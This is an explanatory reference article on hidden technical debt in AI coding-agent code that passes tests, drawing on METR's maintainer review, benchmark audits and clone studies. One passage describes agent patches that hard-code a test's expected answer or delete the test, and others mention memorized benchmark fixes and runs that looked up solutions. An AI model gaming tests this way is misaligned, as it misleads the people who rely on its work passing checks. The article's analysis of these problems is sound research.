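# Hidden technical debt from quickly accepted AI-agent code

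## What technical debt is and how accepted agent code can add to it

Technical debt refers to shortcomings in code that save effort now but make later changes harder. Every software project has some. AI coding agents are programs in which a language model edits a project's files, runs commands and reports when it has finished. They can add technical debt quickly because they write code faster than people can read it, and people accept much of that code based on its test results.

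*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was given a chain of five tasks in seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. In the fourth task, the agent wrote a function, `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from the numbers in that group. The fifth task required summaries of numbers centered in the same way, and the instructions listed the earlier function and encouraged its reuse. The agent read the whole function, then wrote the same logic from scratch. Its new code passed all ten tests but ran to 262 lines, while a reference solution that called the existing function needed 68.

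The printed code has another feature, on which Ma and colleagues do not comment. To sort rows into groups it compares values, and it contains this fallback for comparisons that go wrong:

```python
try:
    return bool(left == right)
except Exception:
    return False
```

Programmers call this swallowing an error. The code returns the same result when two values differ and when it fails to compare them, so a row with a value it can't compare drops out of its group, and the average is calculated from fewer rows without warning. Real charts may never trigger this error, but a score of ten out of ten doesn't establish that.

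Now suppose a maintainer decides that the library should center on the median instead of the mean. This would be a small edit if there were only one function, but with two, the maintainer has to know that both exist and change each one. If they find only one, two summaries of the same data will differ without any warning. If the swallowed error also affects the result, whoever investigates starts from a slightly wrong number instead of an error message that points to the line. Everyone who works on that part of the library, human or agent, also has about 200 unnecessary lines to read.

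### Debt, principal and interest

The comparison with debt goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 report on software for managing investments, *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like borrowing, which speeds development if the team promptly repays the debt by rewriting the code. Until then, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt," and unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill. Cunningham also granted that immature code "may work fine" and satisfy the customer completely, so the comparison applied to working code from the start.

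His report uses neither "technical debt" nor "principal"; later writers added both terms. *Technical Debt* (2019), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives the example of a feature that would take four days to add to a clean code base but takes six in a muddled one. The two extra days are interest, and the five days needed to clean up the muddle are the principal. Cleaning up first would make one feature take nine days instead of six, but three similar features would take 17 days instead of 18. Unlike bank interest, interest on code is due only when somebody changes that code, so a muddled module that nobody touches adds no extra work.

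Researchers at a 2016 seminar agreed on a more formal definition of technical debt, recorded in *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016). They defined it as design or implementation constructs that are "expedient in the short term" but can make future changes more costly or impossible. The definition limits the damage to internal qualities, mainly how easily people can maintain and extend the system. Latent defects, which are faults in accepted code that no test or user has yet exposed, are therefore a borderline case. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also counts incorrect behavior and security weaknesses as debt. The broader definition suits agent code because a copied function and a swallowed error can be in the same patch, and the same checks can miss both.

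Industry examples from the seminar suggested that the most significant technical debt comes from design trade-offs, which measurements of code quality do not detect. This is a concern for much of the research on AI-written code, because a count of tool warnings may miss that debt.

Teams sometimes take on technical debt deliberately, skipping a piece of work to meet a release date and planning to come back to it. *Technical Debt* (McConnell, 2007) distinguishes this from unintentional debt, and compares the accumulation of hundreds or thousands of tiny shortcuts to credit-card debt, which grows faster than people think and is hard to track afterwards. It recommends listing each shortcut with an estimate of the effort needed to repair it. That works only for shortcuts somebody has noticed. In the seaborn case, nobody chose to have two centering routines, so no list would contain them.

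Programmers have long disagreed about whether an unnoticed mess in code counts as "debt". Robert Martin, a well-known writer on programming, held that it does not. *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009), also on Fowler's site, argues that the metaphor is useful whether or not the code is a mess, and sorts debt by whether it is deliberate or inadvertent and whether it is prudent or reckless. Cunningham took a stricter view in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a 2009 video, saying that he was never in favor of writing code poorly. By debt he meant code that honestly reflects a partial understanding, which the team repays by revising the code to reflect what it has since learned. Agent code that nobody has read fits this definition poorly, because the team may have learned nothing from producing it and so have little new understanding to revise it with.

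### The working vocabulary

Projects commonly take in code through pull requests (PRs), which are proposed sets of changes, such as a fix to date sorting, that the maintainers may merge, send back or reject. A PR is mergeable if it is good enough for them to accept. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected one, such as `assert mean([1, 3]) == 2`. Static analysis automatically inspects code, without running it, for suspect patterns such as a name that the code uses but never defines. Liu and colleagues show this error in Intel's librealsense project, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it. The code failed when run, and more than three weeks passed before a maintainer committed a fix.

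A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to understand or change, though the code may run correctly. The catch-everything `except Exception` in the seaborn patch is one. A code clone is code that repeats other code, either in its text or only in what it does, like `total / count` in one file and `sum(x) / len(x)` in another. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, for instance by deleting one of two clones and pointing its callers to the other. Churn is the share of newly written lines that developers change or delete soon afterwards, commonly within two weeks. If a developer adds 100 lines on Monday and rewrites 12 by the following Friday, the churn is 12%. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function: one if the function has no branches, and one more for each `if`. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) counts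 functions that score above 10 as highly complex when measuring how concentrated complexity is in a few places.

### Why passing tests is only a proxy

Someone who requests a change wants code that behaves correctly in every situation that will come up and that other people can keep working on. A test suite contains a finite list of situations and expected results. Passing it is evidence, and often good evidence, that the request has been met, but doesn't guarantee it.

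Part of the difference is behavior that nobody wrote a test for. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how a patch can follow the prompt, match the local style, pass the available tests and still break a business rule that no one has put into the repository. As a hypothetical example, a refund function might pass tests that check the amounts but let employees approve their own refunds, which the company forbids. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites work in which strengthened tests rejected about one in five patches from top agents that had previously counted as correct. In its own experiments, an outdated instruction led agents to run a test command that executed no tests and appeared to succeed.

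Tests cover error handling least, which helps explain how a swallowed error gets through. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured which of the lines that agents added were run by a test. In 64.8% of 1,664 merged Python pull requests, the project's existing tests ran none of the changed lines. No test ran 81% of the lines inside error-catching blocks in Python or 86% in Java, though the Java figure rests on only 43 lines. Agents wrote their own tests in some of these pull requests, but in Python those tests raised coverage in fewer than a quarter of the pull requests that had them. The sample relies heavily on one agent, OpenAI's Codex, and on projects that the researchers could build, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

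Ordinary tests can't detect the rest of the difference. A complete and correct copy of an existing function doesn't make any test fail, so even a perfect test suite would pass both the 262-line version and the 68-line version. Ignoring a helper does sometimes coincide with visible failure. *PAGENT* (2025) describes a failed patch that called Python's own `makedirs()` instead of the project's `ensuredir()` utility, but that patch also left out part of the requested feature.

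Other checks can catch what tests cannot. A maintainer who knows the project and reads the patch may well ask why it does not call the existing function. A static-analysis tool in the merge process can flag the broad `except`. A colleague building on the change next week may complain before the problem spreads. These checks take time, and people who accept code as soon as its tests pass skip them. Liu and colleagues cite one Anthropic repository, an experimental C compiler, to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in 3,957 commits within a few weeks. They think it unlikely that people reviewed all of that code thoroughly.

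Early results from having another agent read the code are poor, though the approach may yet become a good one. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished implementations were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

A poor patch is different from one that exploits the tests. Suppose the only test of a function is `total([2, 3]) == 5`. A patch that returns 5 whenever it sees that list exploits the test, as does a patch that deletes the test, and neither does what the requester wanted. A patch that adds up any list correctly, but duplicates a routine the project already has, does what was asked but adds technical debt. More tests, hidden from the agent, will quickly expose the hard-coded answer, but no number of them will expose the duplication. Most of the debt at issue in accepted agent code is of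 this second kind, and it can arise without any attempt to cheat.

### A simple model of inflow, removal and feedback

Whether such debt matters in the long run depends on what happens to it after the merge. A small model makes the possibilities easier to see. It is this reference's own illustration, not a result from any study:

debt next period = (1 − r) × debt now + a + k × debt now

A period is one batch of accepted code. The inflow, a, is the new debt that each batch adds. The removal rate, r, is the share of existing debt that later work eliminates in each period. Feedback, k, is the extra new debt that existing debt causes. *SlopCodeBench*'s running example is a code-search tool. An agent that hard-wires the rules for one programming language into the first version faces cascading rewrites whenever the tool has to support more languages. If the agent squeezes the new cases into the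 old structure instead, old debt has produced new debt. Interest is the extra effort that debt causes, such as the two extra days, whereas feedback is extra debt. A muddled module can add two extra days of work every time without making the next module any worse, in which case k is zero.

Suppose a = 10, r = 0.2 and debt starts at zero. With k = 0, debt climbs to 50 and levels off, because at that point each period removes the same 10 that it adds. With k = 0.1, feedback from existing debt raises that level to 100. With k = 0.25, existing debt creates more new debt than work removes, so the total grows without limit. In general, debt levels off at a / (r − k) when k is below r, and compounds when k exceeds r.

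| Debt after | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 34 | 41 | 55 |
| 10 periods | 45 | 65 | 126 |
| 20 periods | 49 | 88 | 331 |
| 40 periods | 50 | 99 | 1,208 |

Debt rises in every column at first, so finding more debt after following a project for a few months does not show that debt compounds. In the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, the share of task chains in which an agent had rewritten existing logic rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. This is a large inflow, but the measure gives no information about r. It cannot fall, because a chain stays counted once it contains one duplicate.

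If agents double the number of batches and the team also doubles its cleanup, the debt ceiling stays the same and the project reaches it sooner. If people do the cleanup and their hours stay fixed, the removal rate per batch drops by about half. In the example, the ceiling then doubles to 100 with no feedback, and a k of 0.15, which was harmless before, is enough to make debt compound.

The model is crude because debt is not one quantity, r and k will not stay constant, and people rewrite or abandon real projects before debt becomes infinite. But it turns two common expectations into claims that can be checked against evidence. One is that fast iteration corrects its own faults, because changes take little effort, an agent fixes whatever breaks or gets in the way, and another agent can refactor on request. This assumes that r is high and k is low. The other is that faults pile up, because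 nobody removes debt they don't know about and agents build on whatever they find. This assumes that r is low and k is large enough to overtake it.

Early benchmark results don't clearly support either side. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests without telling them about mistakes, and the agents later fixed only 14–33% of the test failures, depending on the model. Requests failed about twice as often when they started from a broken repository as when they started from a clean one. Both findings favor the pessimists. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, also found that agents did 5.6 percentage points worse when building on their own earlier changes than on the developers'. But that disadvantage disappeared where the inherited code passed all earlier tests, which suggests that feedback comes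 mostly from broken behavior and much less from clumsy structure, at least over the three successive changes they examined. None of these numbers measures the model's r or k, because the repair figure covers a whole chain of requests rather than one period, and a count of failing tests leaves out the second centering routine in seaborn.

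## Maintainers' review of patches that pass the tests

One way to estimate how much debt gets past a test suite is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge patches that passed it. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, did this with agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which AI companies regularly reported their models' coding scores. It concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. This is evidence only about how much debt could enter a codebase, because nobody merged the patches or built anything on them.

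### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each problem in the benchmark comes from a real issue, such as a bug report, that developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. After the agent edits the files, an automated grader runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the agent resolved the issue. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the agent broke anything else. A patch has to pass every test in both sets.

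The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified means that people screened the problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers examined 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three developers on each problem. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three saw a serious fault, such as a vague description or a test that would fail a valid solution. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the remainder became the benchmark. The developers expected fewer than 10% of those 500 to take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

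Annotators mainly screened for unfairness to the agent. They could report a test that a wrong patch could easily pass, but nobody asked them whether a passing patch would be good enough for the project to keep.

### Four maintainers, five models

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. Epoch AI, another research organization, generated the patches by running five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human fixes for these issues changed about 17 lines on average.

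METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project in its historical state, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub much as they would any other pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for each refusal, and estimated from 0 to 100% how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches. The counts for the five models total 265 patches that had passed the tests, so the other 31 are presumably the failing patches that METR used for a side check described below.

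Two of METR's choices favored the agents. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and it removed stray debugging files from the patches before review. A team that merged the agents' work as delivered would have lacked those tests and had the debugging files in its codebase.

### The correction by human patches

Maintainers do not judge patches consistently, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the same projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. The grader's scores need no such correction because every human patch passes the tests. Many of the maintainers' rejections of human patches must have concerned finishing touches, because about 85% of these patches scored 80% or more on the progress scale.

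After the correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Before it, the gap was 34.9 points. Both figures count a patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. Because the two gaps differ only by the division, simple arithmetic recovers the averages behind them:

| Average over the five models | Before correction | After correction |
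|---|---|---|
| Issues where the patch passed the tests | 58% | 58% |
| Issues where maintainers would accept the patch | 23% | 33% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Share of passing patches that maintainers would accept | 39% | 58% |

On these figures, the corrected rejection rate among passing patches is about 42%, which METR rounds up to "roughly half". LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives a rejection rate between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, but that range matches the uncorrected results.

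The correction rests on only 47 patches, and METR's standard error does not include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be between 54% and 80%. Repeating the correction with those limits gives a gap of roughly 15 to 29 points, so there is little doubt that a gap exists, though its exact size is uncertain.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of passing patches that were actually good enough would be about 51%, not 58%. Maintainers do let faults through. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged, and found that nine brought no significant speed-up or made the code slower on the main workload. Performance is hard to judge by reading code, so maintainers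 may catch other kinds of fault more often, but their approval is still a proxy for quality, though a stricter one than passing the tests.

### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorts the refusals by main reason. "Core functionality" means the patch does not resolve the issue or has bugs. "Breaks other code" means it damages unrelated code. "Code quality" covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards. A few refusals have no recorded reason.

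If a team had merged these patches because they passed the tests, those that failed on core functionality or broke other code would have added latent defects that the tests had missed. The patches refused for code quality would have added maintainability debt, because their code works but is harder to change. METR counts each patch under only one reason, so a patch counted as having a bug may also be badly written, and the code-quality category probably understates how much badly written code the maintainers saw.

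Across four Anthropic models, the debt in passing patches seems to have shifted from hidden bugs toward poor structure and style, and then to have shrunk somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Maintainers accepted more of them but also found more functional faults in those that passed. Acceptances barely rose with Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

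GPT-5 is an exception to that progression. It passed about as many tests as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did substantially worse on code quality.

The same pattern appears when METR converts the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
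|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The individual horizon values are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts only the broad finding that horizons are much longer when measured by the tests than by the maintainers' decisions.

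Commentators have interpreted the refusals differently. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasizes that a meaningful share of them were for basic functional errors. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul told LeadDev that patches were rarely refused for breaking other code, and that judgments of style are the maintainer's opinion. The same reviewers refused a third of the human patches, which supports his point about style. But the correction already accounts for the reviewers' average strictness, and whether a patch fixes the reported bug doesn't depend on the maintainer's opinion.

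### Two patches from an earlier study

METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study that preceded the maintainers' review, prints several agent patches beside the human versions. One task for the JavaScript library stdlib was to write a function that slices text by grapheme clusters, the units a reader sees as single characters. A family emoji, for instance, is one cluster made of several joined symbols. The agent's function passed the 26 test cases that the human developers had written.

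The library already had a function for counting clusters, `numGraphemeClusters`. The human version calls it, but the agent wrote its own helper to find every break between clusters and added redundant checks of the argument types. The agent's code also has a branch that can never run, which METR does not comment on. It sets `count` to the number of breaks plus one, then checks whether `count` is zero. METR judged the two versions functionally identical and put the repair time at 15 minutes. This is maintainability debt, like the second centering routine in seaborn.

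The other patch was for hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. A user had asked it to support type aliases, which are new names for existing types. The core of the agent's solution was two lines:

```python
if types.is_a_type_alias(thing):
    return _from_type(thing.__value__)
```

The agent's code looks up the type behind the alias and generates data for that type. Users of hypothesis can register their own recipe for generating a type's values, but the code ignores any recipe registered for the alias. Someone whose recipe asked for the letter "a" would get ordinary integers, with no error message. Two of the human-written tests covered registered recipes, so the agent failed this task. Without those tests, the patch would have passed with a latent defect.

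A third case is harder to classify as a defect because nobody had written down the intended behavior. METR's reviewer looked at an agent's loop that skips missing array elements, where the human version passes them on. No test covered the difference, and the reviewer could not tell from the request which behavior was right.

The 2025 study used harder tasks than the maintainers' review. Its 18 issues had taken experienced developers 1.3 hours on average, and the human patches averaged more than 500 lines. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff, rather than maintainers, then examined 15 patches and judged that none could be merged as is.

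Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, too few to give a reliable rate. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task. This gives a rough figure for the principal of the debt. The 2026 review left out the one problem that all four shared, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

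### How well the result holds up

METR does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting would probably remove many of the quality problems. The rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much bad code enters a project where someone reviews each patch and sends it back for revision. It is a better estimate for a team that merges as soon as the tests pass, although such a team might also give its agent better instructions than those in Epoch AI's general-purpose setup.

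The review also differed from review in a live project. The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical. They also had no continuous integration (the automated builds, tests and style checks that many projects run on every pull request), because METR could not keep those tools working on old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. In a live project, an agent might fix a formatting mistake as soon as a style checker flagged it, but here the mistake could count against the patch.

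Blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might remember a human patch that the project had merged, or recognize a model's coding style. If that led reviewers to favor human patches, it would widen the gap. Maintainers also saw the same issue several times with different patches, so METR tested whether they grew stricter or more lenient over time and found no sign of either.

The gap appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect either stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer. The uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points when METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

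METR also found weak evidence that the gap was widening. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. If the trend is real, models were improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code. But the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR keeps only models that were state of the art at release. That filter removes only GPT-5, whose code quality was poor, so much of the apparent trend comes from one model. In scikit-learn, the estimate has the opposite sign.

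According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold gap will soon close. That is plausible for skills that training rewards. But code quality is much harder to score automatically than a test result, and results for five models from 2024 and 2025 are not enough to tell whether it will improve as quickly.

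### Tests that reject good patches

METR's comparison assumes that the grader rarely fails a patch that maintainers would have merged. METR supports this with the side check of 31 failing patches on 27 issues, in which it found one issue where the grader had rejected valid work. It did not choose those patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. Still, the assumption agrees with Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

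OpenAI, which had created the benchmark's verified version, reached a much harsher verdict two weeks before METR published. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

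- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description never mentioned. For a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A solution that works but gives the function another name fails at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra functionality. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.
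- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests will be concentrated among those. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark. A patch that fails a flawed test may still be bad. If METR's 95 issues contained the same 16%, and every agent patch for those issues failed the tests despite being as good as a human one, the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to about 8. So METR's headline gap may well overstate how much the benchmark exaggerates agents' usefulness.

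The share of passing patches that maintainers refused is more reliable, because it involves no failing patches and so doesn't depend on the assumption. It is also the number that matters for technical debt, because a team that relies on tests never merges failing patches.

OpenAI's audit found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the human fixes or problem texts from memory, evidently because they had been in the model's training data. GPT-5.2 gave the exact change that the Django project had made when it was shown a fragment of one issue. A memorized human fix will usually pass the tests and will probably look acceptable to a maintainer. If METR's models had also memorized fixes, the maintainers' acceptance rate may be higher than it would be for new work. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, because leaked solutions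 can make rivals' models look better, though the examples OpenAI printed are easy to check.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's second audit, which covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and AI agents and engineers then examined them. The agent-assisted review judged 27.4% of all 731 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

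In this second audit, OpenAI looked for tests that were too strict and for tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The second fault bears directly on latent defects because it lets incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The earlier audit was poorly suited to finding such tests because it examined only problems that o3 tended to fail, and a lenient test is more likely to belong to a problem that models pass. METR's maintainers found evidence of the same weakness in patches that the grader had approved despite functional faults.

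### Evidence on newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of METR's review with models released in 2026. The newest model in that review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Current models may do considerably better or fail in other ways.

The nearest substitute comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to build, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers wrote down in advance what a mergeable solution must do, and tests, scripts and language models check patches against these criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches earn a weighted share of the points.

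Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set. These scores are not merge rates, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. The share of patches without a blocking fault must therefore be at least as high as the score. No maintainer reads the finished patches, which avoids the inconsistency METR had to correct for but leaves part of the judgment to another language model. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't easily check the tasks because they are private.

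One published example shows debt that an ordinary test would have trouble catching. A maintainer of a C++ program asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that every warning should go through. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream, `std::cerr`. The output is the same for now, but if a later developer changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line will go there and the rest will still appear on the screen. The patch failed because the maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocking requirement.

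Scores have since risen. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100 hardest tasks, a figure Anthropic itself reported in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says this revised version of the benchmark gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions on the internet. Because the version changed, it is unclear how much of the rise from 34.3% is real improvement. The rise fits Becker's expectation, but neither score measures how many of the patches that pass ordinary tests would now satisfy a maintainer.

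## Duplicate code in merged agent pull requests

Maintainers of live projects accept most of the pull requests that agents help to write. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Unlike the patches that METR's maintainers judged, these were submitted to be merged. The projects merged 475 of them (83.8%), compared with 91.0% of an equal number of pull requests that the same people submitted without the agent.

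Of the merged agent pull requests, 54.9% contained a single commit, so nobody revised them after submission, compared with 58.5% of human pull requests. When people did revise agent work, they most often fixed bugs (47.7% of cases), and they restructured code in 27.1% of cases.

These figures show that agent work is useful enough to keep, but not how closely reviewers compared it with the rest of the project. Half of the merged agent pull requests were accepted within 1.23 hours of opening, about as fast as the human ones. Projects closed 59 of the 92 rejected agent pull requests without giving a reason. Among the rest, Watanabe and colleagues attribute two rejections to poor design choices and one to needless complexity, and they have no category for duplicating existing project code. Either these pull requests contained little duplication or reviewers seldom objected to it. The sample dates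 from February to April 2025, the first weeks after Claude Code's release, so current agents may do better or worse.

### How a bug survives in the second copy

Researchers sort code clones into four types. Type-1 clones are identical except for spacing and comments, Type-2 clones also differ in names, and Type-3 clones have some lines added, removed or changed. Type-4 clones, also called functional clones, do the same thing with different code. The second centering routine in seaborn was close to Type-4.

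As a hypothetical example, suppose a hotel's booking software has this function for counting the nights of a stay:

```python
def nights(check_in, check_out):
    return (check_out - check_in).days
```

An agent that has to add a city tax, charged per night, doesn't call `nights`. It writes its own version:

```python
def stay_length(booking):
    seconds = (booking.end - booking.start).total_seconds()
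    return int(seconds // 86400)
```

Both functions wrongly count complete 24-hour periods instead of nights. A guest who arrives at 15:00 on June 1 and leaves at 11:00 on June 3 stays two nights but only 44 hours, so each function returns 1. The tests still pass because they use stays that begin and end at noon.

Months later, the hotel's accountant notices that guests are paying for too few nights. A developer traces the fault to `nights`, changes it to compare calendar dates, and adds a test with the 44-hour stay. The test passes, and the room charge is now correct. But the city tax is still calculated from `stay_length`, so the same invoice has a room charge for two nights and city tax for only one.

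Nothing in the repair would have led the developer to the second copy. Searching for `nights(` or `.days` doesn't find it, the new test never calls it, and a tool that looks for repeated text finds no line in common. Both functions were based on the same misunderstanding, but since the repair they count nights differently. Anyone who later finds both may reasonably assume the difference is deliberate, perhaps because the tax office has its own definition of a night.

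A functional clone does no harm if its logic is correct and never has to change, and programmers sometimes keep two copies on purpose so that two parts of a system can change separately. But *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens and others, 2009) as evidence that inconsistent changes to duplicated code are a major source of defects.

### Redundancy in the crewAI repository

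Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much agents repeat existing code in this way. They started with AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests by coding agents and people, and kept the 3,858 from Python repositories with more than 500 stars (bookmarks that indicate a project's popularity). Because their redundancy measure takes a lot of computation, they applied it only to the 617 pull requests from crewAI, a framework for building AI agents and the most active repository in the dataset.

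For each pull request, the researchers listed every function in the project before the change. A model called CodeSage-Large turned each function into an embedding, a long list of numbers that should be similar for functions that do similar things, even if they are worded differently. The researchers then used a tool called PyRef to remove functions that had only been moved or renamed, because these look new in a record of changed lines, and embedded the remaining functions that the pull request added.

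The similarity of two embeddings is their cosine, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A pull request's score is the highest similarity between any new function and any existing one:

redundancy score = max over new functions f and existing functions g of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here v(f) is the embedding of f. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.10, 0.25 and 0.70, its score is 0.70. Huang and colleagues used the maximum rather than the average because a single rewritten core routine is enough to cause trouble later.

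The agents' pull requests scored 0.2867 on average, 1.87 times the human average of 0.1532, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups had similar shares of low scores, but agents had more scores between 0.3 and 0.8. More familiar measurements across the full set of 3,858 pull requests showed almost no difference. Agents and people added about the same number of lines per changed file, and of more than 22,000 file changes, only 11 added highly complex code, five by agents and six by people.

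It is less clear what the gap in redundancy consists of. The score measures how similar two functions are, and Huang and colleagues set no threshold for counting them as clones. A score of 0.5 might come from a rewritten helper or from two unrelated functions that call the same service. The researchers checked only ten results by hand.

The averages are also suspiciously low. In a project with many functions, almost any new function should resemble an existing one to a fair degree, so an average of 0.15 suggests that many pull requests scored zero, presumably because they added no function. Suppose every pull request that adds a function scores 0.6, whether an agent or a human wrote it. That would produce the published averages if 48% of agent pull requests and 26% of human ones added a function, with no difference in redundancy. A pull request that adds many functions also has more chances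 of a high maximum.

Tests may also account for some of the redundancy. Watanabe and colleagues found test changes in 18.8% of merged agent pull requests and 4.5% of human ones. Test functions tend to look alike, and Huang and colleagues don't mention excluding them. They also don't mention limiting their analysis to merged pull requests, so some of the redundant code may never have entered crewAI.

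The result is therefore consistent with agents overlooking existing helpers, but it does not establish that they add twice as many clones to the project. The benchmark by Ma and colleagues is stronger evidence that agents reimplement existing logic at all.

### Copied text in a larger sample

A much larger comparison appears to contradict this. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,816 files containing AI-generated code with 36,467 human-written files from the same repositories, matched by language and roughly by length. In the latest version, 27.57% of the lines in human files were duplicates, compared with 14.29% in AI files. An earlier version gave 25.89% and 18.69%. Nearly all the difference in that earlier version came from text repeated across files, and repetition within a file was below 2% for both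 groups.

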